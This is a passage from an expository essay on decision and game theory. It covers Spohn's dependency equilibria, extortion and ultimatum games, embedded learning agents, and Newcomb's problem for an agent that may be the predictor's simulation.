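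At *x* = 1/2 the four probabilities are 3/8, 1/8, 1/8 and 3/8. If Ann cooperates, Bob cooperates with probability 3/4, so cooperating is worth 0.75 × 2 = 1.5. If she defects, he cooperates with probability 1/4, so defecting is worth 0.25 × 3 + 0.75 × 1 = 1.5. The two acts are equally good for Ann, and likewise for Bob. This distribution isn't a correlated equilibrium, because a player told to cooperate would think the other 75% likely to cooperate whatever she did, and so would expect 2.5 from defecting and only 1.5 from cooperating.

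In general, both acts are worth 1 + *x*. At *x* = 0 both players defect, and at *x* = 1 both cooperate and get 2 each. A second family, which crosses this one at *x* = 1/2, includes equilibria with unequal payoffs, such as one that gives Ann 2 and Bob 1. No dependency equilibrium gives either player more than joint cooperation does.

These equilibria require a strong correlation between the players' choices. If Bob cooperates with probability *c* when Ann cooperates and *d* when she defects, cooperating is worth 2*c* to her and defecting is worth 1 + 2*d*. She might do either only if these values are equal, which requires *c* − *d* = 1/2. So if a player might do either, the other player must be exactly 50 percentage points more likely to cooperate when the first cooperates than when the first defects.

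### Acts that nobody performs

When both players are certain to cooperate, the probability that Bob cooperates given that Ann defects is undefined, because Ann never defects. Spohn avoids this problem by treating the distribution as the limit of a sequence of distributions that give every outcome a positive probability. The distribution is a dependency equilibrium if the conditions hold in the limit. As *x* approaches 1 in the family above, the values of cooperating and defecting both approach 2, so joint cooperation qualifies.

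A different sequence would give a different answer. If Ann and Bob each rarely defect by accident, independently of each other, then Bob is still almost certain to cooperate when Ann defects, and defecting is worth nearly 3. Spohn's definition requires only that *some* sequence work, so joint cooperation qualifies if one can coherently take Ann's defecting as a sign that Bob is defecting too. The same choice came up in Newcomb's problem, where two-boxing could mean either that the agent had decided on two boxes or that it had abandoned its decision to take one.

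### The shared past

Spohn had the idea in the early 1980s and put it aside because he doubted that it made sense. If Ann's choice depends on Bob's and Bob's on hers, there seems to be a causal loop. His later answer relies on the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's principle that when two things are correlated and neither causes the other, they have a common cause. In Spohn's reflexive models, each act results from the agent's state of mind, and Ann's and Bob's states of mind had plenty of time to affect each other before the arrest. Spohn and colleagues point out that the two criminals have had a long career together and needn't give up their entangled beliefs when the police separate them.

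A causal theorist will reply that a player's own act has no causes in the model the player uses to choose. It therefore can't share a cause with the other player's act, so the two acts must be independent. Spohn and colleagues think this reply overlooks the players' states of mind. They are right that someone who knows both players may expect them to act alike. But a common cause doesn't settle whether Ann should use that correlation when she chooses, which is the old dispute about Newcomb's problem.

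Spohn's advice that people with the smoking gene should smoke creates a problem for him here. If something in the past, such as the same upbringing, shaped both Ann's and Bob's decisions, then Ann is like the people with the gene, and by the same reasoning she should defect. For a shadow arrow to run between the two acts, her decision must itself have influenced Bob's, and his must also have influenced hers if he is to reason the same way. Years of contact can produce this mutual influence gradually, as each responds to the other's leanings, but their final decisions can't each have caused the other.

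### Why keep the dependence?

Spohn says the players are "free to break the entanglement" between their choices, in which case they defect, or to maintain it and cooperate. In his project outline, he calls the freedom to stick to a mutually advantageous dependence fundamental to all human affairs.

If both players cooperate, they get 2 each instead of 1. But once Ann is in her cell, nothing she does affects Bob, and defecting gets her 1 more than cooperating whatever he does. If she is sure that he will cooperate, she expects 3 from defecting and 2 from cooperating. She could respond that if she defects, Bob probably will too, but that gives only an evidential agent a reason to cooperate, not a standard causal one. Spohn and colleagues accept that dependency equilibria build on evidential theory much as Nash equilibria build on causal theory, but add that these equilibria needn't be read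 that way, given the underlying causal story.

Before the arrest, a causal agent may have its own reason to bind itself to cooperate. If Bob can still observe Ann and will respond to what he sees, she should bind herself whenever doing so raises the chance that he cooperates by more than 50 percentage points. This threshold is the same as in the dependency equilibria because the payoffs are the same and only the direction of influence differs. But Bob must be someone who cooperates with cooperators, and a standard causal agent doesn't do that unless it has bound itself.

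The game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten described a way to do this with ordinary causes. Ann first commits to cooperate if Bob commits too, and then Bob commits. Both have a reason to do so because an outside mechanism penalises anyone who breaks a commitment. Spohn hopes to do without the mechanism. Even if the players can keep a commitment by resolve alone, each must still make it while the other can detect it.

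A simpler argument for cooperating appeals to symmetry. The two prisoners are in the same situation and reason in the same way, so they will do the same thing, and both cooperating is better than both defecting. Spohn agrees with the conclusion but thinks symmetry alone doesn't show that cooperating is rational, since two defectors also do the same thing. It is also hard to see how the argument could apply to asymmetric games such as extortion.

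### Which outcomes qualify

Every Nash equilibrium is also a dependency equilibrium, because the two conditions are the same when the choices are independent. Spohn also proves that any definite pair of acts is a dependency equilibrium if it is at least as good for both players as some Nash equilibrium.

The proof mixes the pair of acts with a small chance of the Nash equilibrium and lets that chance shrink to zero. Ann then departs from her act in the pair only when the players are in the Nash equilibrium, where she can get no more than her Nash payoff, and by assumption the pair gives her at least that much. In the prisoner's dilemma, joint cooperation qualifies because it gives both players more than the Nash equilibrium of joint defection. One-sided defection does not qualify, because the cooperating player gets 0 and would get at least 1 by defecting, however the players' acts are correlated.

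Some dependency equilibria are worse than every Nash equilibrium. In a game Spohn calls Bach or Stravinsky, a couple want to attend a concert together but prefer different composers. They get 2 and 1 if they meet at one concert, 1 and 2 if they meet at the other, and nothing if they miss each other. In one dependency equilibrium they always miss each other, because each takes their own choice of concert as a sign that the other has gone elsewhere. Each then expects to get nothing at either concert, so neither has a reason to change. Spohn considers the most attractive equilibria to be those that no other dependency equilibrium improves on, but the definition also allows the others.

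### Rejected offers in the ultimatum game

In the ultimatum game, a proposer suggests how to divide a sum of money, and a responder accepts or rejects the division. If the responder rejects it, neither gets anything. People often reject small offers, which is puzzling because a little money is better than none. Spohn says that fair divisions, and also the rejection of an insufficient offer, are dependency equilibria. He presents the fair divisions as an advance because he takes the game's only Nash equilibrium to be extremely unfair. But a fair division can also be a Nash equilibrium, because if the responder's policy is to accept only a fair split, the proposer does best to offer one. Game theorists usually set this equilibrium aside because the responder would do better to accept a low offer if one came.

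Rejection needs more care. Suppose there are 10 dollars, and the proposer can offer an even split or keep 9 and offer 1. It can't be an equilibrium for the proposer to be certain to make the low offer and the responder to be certain to reject it, because the responder would get at least 1 by accepting everything. But rejection can occur some of the time, as with these probabilities:

| | Responder accepts only the even split | Responder accepts either offer |
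|---|---|---|
| Proposer offers 5 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Proposer offers 1 | 0.20 | 0.25 |

An even offer earns the proposer 5. The responder accepts a low offer 25 times out of 45, so a low offer also earns the proposer 9 × 25/45 = 5 on average. A responder who accepts only even splits gets an even offer 60% of the time, which is worth 3. A responder who accepts anything gets an even offer half the time and a low one half the time, which is worth 2.5 + 0.5 = 3. Neither player can do better, and the responder rejects an offer in one game out of five. No Nash equilibrium of this game includes rejections, because if low offers were possible and independent of the responder's policy, the responder would do better to accept them.

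So Spohn's claim holds for mixtures of this kind. The responder's policy of rejecting low offers makes up for its cost because an even offer is more likely when the responder has it, 60% against 50%. Once a low offer has been made, rejecting it costs the responder a dollar, and a better offer is no longer possible. The equilibrium explains why someone might have the policy, but it doesn't give a responder who reconsiders at that point a reason to carry it out.

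### Extortion as a game

The running example has the same difficulty at higher stakes. Let the threatener choose whether to commit itself to a threat, and let the victim choose a policy for responding. The threatener's payoff comes first, and the threatener receives what the victim pays:

| | Victim pays if threatened | Victim refuses if threatened |
|---|---|---|
| Threaten | 100, −100 | −10, −1,000 |
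| No threat | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

"Threaten, pay" is a Nash equilibrium, because the threatener would give up 100 by not threatening and the victim would lose another 900 by refusing. "No threat, refuse" is also a Nash equilibrium, because the threatener would lose 10 by threatening and the victim loses nothing by refusing when there is no threat. Both are therefore dependency equilibria. "Threaten, refuse", where the threatener loses 10 and the victim loses 1,000, is neither a Nash equilibrium nor a dependency equilibrium. Whatever either believes about the other, the threatener can get 0 by not threatening, and the victim loses at most 100 by paying.

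Spohn's result adds "no threat, pay", which isn't a Nash equilibrium but is just as good for both players as "no threat, refuse". Here the victim would pay, but the threatener still makes no threat because it takes threatening as a sign that the victim will refuse. It is hard to see why a threatener would believe this.

Under this concept, the victim can therefore refuse but doesn't have to, and the victim could already refuse in a Nash equilibrium. Looking for an equilibrium that is better for everyone would favour cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, but it doesn't help here because the threatener prefers "threaten, pay" and the victim prefers "no threat, refuse".

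The choice between them depends on whether the threatener puts the chance of payment above one in eleven, and the victim can influence that estimate only until the evidence date.

In the table, the victim also chooses a policy without knowing whether there is a threat, whereas in the actual case the victim sees the threat first. Game theorists often require that each player's plan be best in every situation the game could reach, a condition they call subgame perfection. Only "threaten, pay" meets it, since a victim facing a committed threat does better to pay. Spohn and colleagues define dependency equilibria only for games in table form, and leave open how to extend them to games where players see each other's moves. If the extension again compared the victim's payoffs given each act, using everything the victim knows, it would favour paying once the victim has the letter.

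### How many equilibria there are

Spohn warned in 2007 that calculating dependency equilibria is messy, because it involves quadratic equations even with two players. *Geometry of Dependency Equilibria* (Portakal and Sturmfels, 2022) studies the equilibria in which every outcome has positive probability. In these equilibria, all of a player's options have the same conditional expected payoff, which gives a set of polynomial equations in the probabilities. The solutions in which the players' choices are independent are the Nash equilibria that give every outcome positive probability.

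A typical game has only finitely many Nash equilibria, but the solutions to these equations usually form a continuous set. With two players and two options each, the set is a curve. With three players and two options each, it has four dimensions. In general, if player *i* has *d<sub>i</sub>* options, the dimension for a typical game is

$$(d_1 d_2\cdots d_n-1)-\big[(d_1-1)+\cdots+(d_n-1)\big]$$

where the first part counts the probabilities one can freely choose and the second counts the equations they must satisfy. Not every solution is a genuine equilibrium, since some include negative or complex "probabilities".

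In the extortion game, such a curve can include a continuous range of equilibria in which the victim is a payer only one time in 101 and refuses ten out of eleven threats, while the threatener breaks even. Across this range, threats occur anywhere from almost never to about 11% of the time, and the victim's average loss runs from almost nothing to almost 100, so a victim who nearly always refuses can lose about as much as one who always pays.

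*Elliptic Curves in Game Theory* (Kidambi, Neuhaus and Portakal, 2025) proves that in every game with the structure of the prisoner's dilemma, infinitely many dependency equilibria are better for both players than joint defection. It also proves that in games with two players and two options each, every Nash equilibrium is a dependency equilibrium in Spohn's sense, even when some acts have zero probability.

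Portakal and Windisch (2024), in *Dependency Equilibria*, treat those cases differently. They let the approximating sequence include negative and even complex numbers, and they require the options' values to become equal in the limit. By their definition, one-sided defection is an equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma, and every definite combination of acts is an equilibrium in a typical game. Because their definition differs from Spohn's, these results don't show that his concept is that permissive. Portakal and Windisch also show that for typical games the set of real solutions has the same dimension as the set of complex ones, so the dimensions above aren't produced by the complex numbers alone.

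One way to shrink the set is to limit which players' choices can depend on each other. Bouyer, Portakal and Sendra-Arranz (2025), in *Totally Mixed Conditional Independence Equilibria of Generic Games*, draw a graph with a link between any two players whose choices may directly depend on each other. A graph with no links gives Nash equilibria, and one with every link gives dependency equilibria. In one of their three-player games, coordination between just two of the players makes all three better off than in the Nash equilibrium. With two players, only one link is possible, so these are the only two cases and the method doesn't help to choose among the dependency equilibria of extortion or the prisoner's dilemma.

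### Learning agents that predict themselves

The equilibrium that players reach may depend on their initial beliefs. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, work this out for idealised learning agents. Ordinary models of learning treat an agent as separate from the world it predicts, but an *embedded* agent treats itself as part of that world, so it predicts its own acts as well as its observations. When it considers cooperating, it takes this as evidence about what kind of world it is in, and therefore about how similar agents will behave. Meulemans and colleagues explicitly describe this as evidential reasoning.

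In their main example, two identical agents play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, with the payoffs above, and care only about the current round. Neither knows that the other is a copy. Each starts with a credence α that it is, and otherwise assumes that the other's rule of behaviour came independently from the same pool of rules. Because they are in fact identical, they always make the same move, and each matching round makes the copy hypothesis more likely. Let *m* be the probability that a rule drawn from the pool would have produced one player's moves so far. The agents cooperate when

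$$\alpha>\frac{m}{1+m}$$

This is equivalent to each being more than 50% confident of facing a copy. The threshold is again the 50-point difference, because only a copy's move changes with one's own. If α is 0.2, the agents defect until *m* falls below 0.25 and then cooperate forever. But if the pool assigns probability 0.3 to rules that would keep defecting in such a history, *m* never falls that far, and the agents always defect.

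So the starting credence determines which equilibrium the agents reach. Meulemans and colleagues favour a high starting credence that the two agents are identical, because a world with two identical agents has a shorter description than a world with two different ones, and their ideal agent gives simpler worlds more credence. This is a reason to expect a copy, but a standard causal agent would defect even if it were certain of facing one.

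A causal learner can also end up cooperating, as they show with a variant of the example. It has to give enough credence to the hypothesis that its environment copies its actions, which would mean that cooperating *makes* the other player cooperate. Nothing it observes contradicts this hypothesis, but the hypothesis is false, because the other player is a separate agent choosing at the same time. The causal rule supports cooperation here only because the agent is wrong about what its action causes.

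Meulemans and colleagues define two equilibria for embedded agents. In a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, each agent does what is best given its beliefs, including those about how its acts correlate with others', and nothing that happens contradicts those beliefs. In an *embedded equilibrium*, the agents also agree on what a departure from their usual behaviour would indicate. In repeated games where everyone sees every move, embedded agents come arbitrarily close to playing a subjective embedded equilibrium if their starting beliefs give some weight to the truth. If they all have the same beliefs, they also approach an embedded equilibrium. Adding private messages like those of Aumann's mediator allows every dependency equilibrium to take this form.

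The weak point is agents' beliefs about acts they never try. In more general settings, where agents don't know the payoffs in advance and see only part of what happens, Meulemans and colleagues prove that *any* combination of definite policies is a subjective embedded equilibrium for some set of beliefs. An agent may be convinced that departing from its policy would be disastrous, and so never depart from it and never find out whether that's true. The same holds for ordinary agents with subjective beliefs. For instance, a victim who always pays might never learn whether threateners leave people alone when they refuse.

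The correlation between copies can predate both of them, because it comes from whoever built them. Embedded agents can therefore cooperate without any earlier commitment, which a standard causal agent has no reason to do. But like other evidential agents, they still pay after seeing a threat when only the current round counts.

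## What if the agent may be inside the predictor's simulation?

A standard causal agent defects against an exact copy of itself because nothing it does affects the copy's choice. This reasoning assumes the agent knows which of the two it is. Suppose a predictor runs a detailed simulation of the agent, which goes through the agent's thoughts in front of simulated boxes. If the agent can't tell whether it is the simulation, its choice may be causing the prediction. The causal rule can then favour one-boxing without any change to the theory.

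### Newcomb's problem with a copy

The statistician Radford Neal complains in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* (2006) that philosophers overlooked how the predictor gets it right so often. Any of a person's memories might affect the choice, so a nearly perfect predictor would have to measure the person's brain and simulate their thinking. On a functionalist view, where anything that works the way a mind does is a mind, this simulation is a conscious being that can't tell it is a simulation. Neal had written a paper on the idea about twenty years earlier, but the journal *Mind* rejected it. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson published the idea independently in November 2005, in *Dude, it’s like you read my mind*.

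Let *s* be the agent's credence that it is the copy, and suppose that it cares about the real agent's money either way. If it is the copy, taking one box puts the million in the real box, whatever the real agent then does. If it is the real agent, taking one box gives up 1,000. One-boxing is therefore better when

$$1{,}000{,}000\,s>1{,}000\,(1-s),\qquad\text{that is, when } s>\tfrac{1}{1001}$$

At *s* = 1/2, one-boxing is ahead by 499,500. *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal, 2026) compares this with the evidential calculation, which gives an advantage of 999,000 if the simulation is perfect. The evidential figure is twice as large because the calculation also includes what the choice indicates about the other instance of the agent, while the causal agent counts only the effects of the choice it is making now.

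Cooper and colleagues point out that the agent here can affect either the act or the prediction, but not both. In Spohn's proposal, by contrast, one decision causes both.

### How likely is it that one is the copy?

The number *s* is a *self-locating* credence, a degree of belief about where or when one is. The standard puzzle about such credences is Sleeping Beauty. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. They wake her once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and erase her memory of the first awakening before the second. "Halfers" think that on waking she should give heads a credence of 1/2, as she did before she was put to sleep. "Thirders" say 1/3, because if the experiment were repeated many times, about a third of the awakenings would follow heads.

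An imperfect predictor raises the same question. Cooper and colleagues model a 75% accurate predictor as one that tosses a coin, then simulates the agent on tails and fills the opaque box at random on heads. A 90% accurate predictor could simulate the agent 80% of the time and fill the box at random otherwise. A halfer has credence 0.8 that there is a copy and assigns half of that to being the copy, so *s* is 0.4. A thirder divides the expected number of simulated choosers, 0.8, by the expected total number of choosers, 1.8, so *s* is about 0.44.

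The general version of the thirder's rule, *generalised thirding*, also goes by the name "self-indication assumption". If #(*x*) is the number of times the agent finds itself in situation *x*, its credence that it is in *x* now is

$$P(x)=\frac{E[\#(x)]}{\sum_{y}E[\#(y)]}$$

where *y* runs over all the situations the agent can't tell apart.

Both answers are far above 1/1001, so halfers and thirders both take one box here. Only the thirder's answer exactly matches the value of early binding. At *s* = 4/9, one-boxing is ahead by about 443,900, which is binding's value before the evidence date, 799,000, divided by 1.8 choosers. A thirder therefore one-boxes whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05%, the same threshold as for binding, while a halfer requires about 50.1%.

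Conitzer shows in *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* that the match is systematic. In games where the payoffs of separate choices add up, a causal thirder always gets the highest payoff an agent could expect in advance, while a causal halfer sometimes doesn't. This makes thirding convenient for causal theorists, though it doesn't prove that thirding is the correct way to assign credence.

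### A threat shown to a copy first

In the extortion case, suppose the threatener first shows its letter to a perfect copy of the victim, and commits to threatening the real victim only if the copy pays. Whoever reads the letter can't tell whether they are the copy or the real victim, and cares about the real victim's losses either way.

If the victim's policy is to pay, both the copy and the real victim see a letter, so *s* = 1/2. Consider a single refusal. If the copy refuses, the real victim never gets a threat and saves 100. If the real victim refuses, it loses 1,000 instead of 100. The expected change is

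$$\tfrac12\times 100-\tfrac12\times 900=-400$$

so the victim keeps paying. If its policy is to refuse, only the copy ever sees a letter, and a victim that receives one can conclude that it is the copy. Paying would then bring a threat down on the real victim, who would refuse it and lose 1,000. So the victim keeps refusing.

| Policy | Who sees a letter | Credence in being the copy | Effect of departing from the policy once | Real victim's loss under the policy |
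|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | The copy and the real victim | 1/2 | −400 | 100 |
| Refuse | Only the copy | 1 | −1,000 | 0 |

Both policies are *stable*, meaning that a causal agent that expects to follow the policy on every other occasion has no reason to depart from it on this one. Both remain stable if the threatener simulates the victim only 98% of the time and otherwise tosses a coin, which makes it 99% accurate. Departing once then lowers the expected outcome by about 403 for a payer and 981 for a refuser.

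A victim that can randomise has a third option that passes the same test, which is to pay with probability 5/9. Paying and refusing then look equally good whenever a letter arrives, but the real victim loses about 278 on average, more than under any other policy. Deliberation will also soon move the victim away from this probability. If it starts out less than 5/9 confident that it would pay, each round of deliberation makes refusing look better, and if it starts out more confident than that, each round makes paying look better.

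So the simulation gives the victim a causal reason to refuse even after receiving the letter, but only if it was already inclined to refuse. Under the theory, a victim set on paying has no way to reach the better policy of refusing. Similarly, the threatener and the victim could get stuck in either of two equilibria.

The result also depends on the stakes. At *s* = 1/2, paying is stable only if refusing costs more than twice what the threatener demands, but in the Retro Blackmail Problem it costs only one and a half times the demand. Suppose the researcher predicts the agent by running its code through the moment when it can rewrite itself to refuse. If an agent that expects to pay rewrites itself, it has an even chance of saving the sum demanded and an even chance of losing an extra half of that sum, so paying isn't stable.

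Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes has a similar result. Suppose the predictor shows the copy a full box, and fills the real one only if the copy leaves the 1,000 behind. An agent that expects to take both boxes knows that the real agent will see an empty box. So if it sees a million, it must be the copy, and it should take one box. Two-boxing is therefore unstable, and one-boxing is stable at *s* = 1/2, for the same reason as when the box was opaque.

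### Best policies and stable policies

Economists encountered self-locating credences in decision problems where an agent forgets what it has already done. The best-known example is Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein's absent-minded driver. His road has two identical exits, and at the second he can't remember whether he has already passed one. Leaving at the first exit is worth 0, leaving at the second is worth 4, and driving past both is worth 1.

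If the driver can't randomise, his best plan is to drive on, for a payoff of 1. But suppose he reaches an exit and thinks it is equally likely to be the first or the second. Leaving now seems to be worth 2, so he wants to change his plan. Battigalli (1997) stresses that the driver's preferences don't change, whereas those of Strotz's planners do.

If the driver can randomise, the best plan is to drive on with probability 2/3 at each exit, which has an expected payoff of 4/3. Under generalised thirding, at each exit he assigns probability 3/5 to being at the first and 2/5 to being at the second. Leaving and driving on then both have an expected payoff of 1.6, so he has no reason to depart from the plan.

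Piccione and Rubinstein proved that this holds generally. In Cooper and colleagues' restatement, if all the agent's instances are exact copies and the agent can randomise, the policy with the best expected payoff in advance is always stable for a causal agent that uses generalised thirding. Oesterheld and Conitzer later showed that a policy is stable exactly when no small shift in probability towards any act would raise the expected payoff by an amount proportional to the shift.

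The best policy meets this condition, but others can too. Always paying the threatener meets it because adding a slight chance of refusing raises the average loss. Paying with probability 5/9 meets it because the average loss peaks there, so tiny changes in the probability barely affect the loss.

*The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) treats stability as an equilibrium concept, an alternative to choosing the best policy in advance. *On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall* (Lambert, Marple and Shoham, 2018) extends Piccione and Rubinstein's approach to games with several players and proves that every finite game has an equilibrium of this kind.

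Even Newcomb's problem can have more than one stable policy. Neal considers a predictor that runs three simulations and goes with the majority. If the simulations and the real agent are all going to take one box, a single simulation can't change the prediction by switching, but the real agent can gain $1,000 by switching, so one-boxing every time is unstable. Neal finds that one-boxing with a probability of about 0.99983 is stable and earns eight cents more on average than one-boxing every time.

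By the same formula, two-boxing every time is also stable, since the other two copies would outvote a single one-boxer. But an agent is unlikely to keep that policy, because deliberation will lead it to the better one if it thinks it has more than about a 1 in 6,000 chance of one-boxing.

### Predictors that don't simulate

The first commenter on Aaronson's post objected that the predictor may not need a complete emulation of the agent. Aaronson's *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) argues that reliable prediction does need one, because a person could base the choice on anything, such as whether the name of some obscure childhood friend has an even number of letters. The paper calls such prediction "you-complete", meaning it requires a model detailed enough to be another copy of you.

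This argument is persuasive for a predictor that almost never makes a mistake, but a predictor that is 80% accurate could do without a simulation. Neal imagines a town settled by Norwegians and Italians, where the predictor looks at church membership, library loans or bowling scores and knows how similar people have chosen before. It never simulates anyone, so *s* is 0 and a causal agent takes both boxes. Neal accepts this, and argues that near-perfect accuracy favours one-boxing only because achieving it would require a simulation.

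Our 90% accurate predictor may or may not use a simulation. A thirder who doesn't know will take one box if its credence that the predictor uses one is above just one in a thousand, because the million is so much larger than the 1,000. If the opaque box held at most 10,000, the agent's credence *s* that it is inside the simulation would have to exceed one in eleven. A victim that expects to pay a threatener would need *s* to exceed 0.9 in order to refuse, and *s* can't be that high with only one simulated copy.

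Cooper and colleagues make the bolder suggestion that an agent should perhaps think it might be the prediction even if the predictor runs no simulation, because whether the agent identifies with something should depend only on how that thing behaves or functions. They work out suitable credences for problems in which other parties' behaviour varies smoothly with the agent's policy, and prove that the best policy is always stable under those credences.

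A causal theorist has little reason to think the agent may be inside a simulation run by the predictor in the Norwegian and Italian town. That predictor uses a table of bowling scores, and nothing in the table deliberates about boxes, so the agent has no evidence that it might be there. Cooper and colleagues say they are looking for beliefs that would justify good policies, but a causal theorist will want evidence for the beliefs first. They also prove that in some problems where a tiny change of policy causes a sudden jump in others' behaviour, no reasonable self-locating credences make the best policy stable.

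The agent's credences must also fit what it can see. Suppose two twins reason identically but wear different coloured shoes. Each can tell from its shoes which twin it is, so a causal agent that accepts this evidence defects. Similarly, if a threatener shows the copy a slightly different letter, a victim who knows about the difference can tell whether it is the copy.

### Copies without minds, and copies that don't care

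If a simulation isn't conscious, an agent that knows it is conscious also knows that it isn't the simulation. Neal agrees that prediction by such a "zombie" simulation should count as prediction from categories, which again favors two-boxing. But an agent that merely doubts functionalism should still take one box. A thirder with a 1% credence that the simulation would be conscious has an *s* of about 0.01, almost ten times the threshold.

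Neal sets aside artificial agents that run on ordinary computers. A predictor could copy one exactly and predict it perfectly, but it is unclear whether two identical runs would be two conscious beings or one. The number of conscious beings may matter less to a causal agent than whether the computation now making the choice could be running on the predictor's machine. If it could, the choice could determine what goes in the box, whether or not the machine is conscious.

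A conscious copy might not care about the real agent's money. It will presumably cease to exist soon after choosing, so a selfish copy gains nothing from either choice. An agent that would be selfish if it were the copy should therefore choose as though it were real, and take both boxes. In his original argument, Neal explicitly assumed that the copy has sympathy for the real agent, or that the agent already meant to give the money to charity.

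In the later paper, Neal argues that it would be bizarre for a copy to lack this sympathy, since its thoughts are almost identical to the real agent's and it can't be sure it isn't the real agent. Neal also doubts that such narrow selfishness is coherent. People change from minute to minute, so someone who cared only about "me" and not about anyone who closely resembled them would have no reason to care about their own future.

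This may go too far, because an ordinary future self is a continuation of the present one and the real agent isn't a continuation of the copy. But in Newcomb's problem, the copy only has to care a little about the real agent. At *s* = 1/2, one-boxing wins as long as the copy values a dollar for the real agent more than a thousandth as much as a dollar for itself.

Extortion is more sensitive to selfishness. If the victim's policy is to refuse, only a copy ever sees a letter, and a completely selfish copy doesn't care whether it pays, so it has no reason to refuse. A small amount of sympathy is again enough to give it a reason.

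### Is the act upstream of the prediction?

The simulation has to include any change of mind the agent has had. The predictor couldn't foresee Ivan's, so a copy of him made on Tuesday would never have read Spohn's paper. On Wednesday Ivan remembers reading it, so he knows he isn't the copy, and he should take both boxes.

Suppose the predictor foresaw Nora's resolve to take one box by simulating her evening with the paper, the resolve itself and her choice the next day. The copy then has the same memories as Nora, and neither can tell which she is. The standard causal advice given earlier, to take both boxes, assumed Nora knew she was the real one. If she doesn't know that, then under the same rule she should take one box.

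An agent that considers rewriting itself on Monday is in a similar position. If the predictor scanned it on Sunday and simulated only an unchanged agent choosing between the boxes, rewriting itself comes too late to affect the prediction. If the simulation also covered Monday, the agent may be the simulated copy, and rewriting itself may cause the predictor to put the million in the box.

Neal rejects Spohn's suggestion that someone who first considers the boxes on Wednesday had already decided earlier, because people can reconsider an old view and reach a quite different conclusion. Prediction by simulation doesn't depend on an early decision, because the simulated copy reconsiders too.

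A standard causal agent takes one box here because it might be the copy, and the copy's choice causes the prediction in the ordinary way. This doesn't show that the agent passes the cutoff, however old the scan is. A predictor with enough computing power could start from a scan of an embryo and simulate the person's whole life up to the choice, but its prediction would still depend on what the copy chooses. That choice is therefore part of the predictor's evidence, so the evidence date can't come before it.

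The simulation reply therefore does not move the cutoff, but it shows that an agent may be acting before the evidence date without knowing it. If the agent found proof that it was the real one, it would take both boxes, or pay the threatener, as a standard causal agent does. Such proof would have to be missing from the simulation, since a copy that saw the same thing would draw the same conclusion. Functional decision theory and Barnett's policy-based theory would still recommend taking one box, even with such proof.
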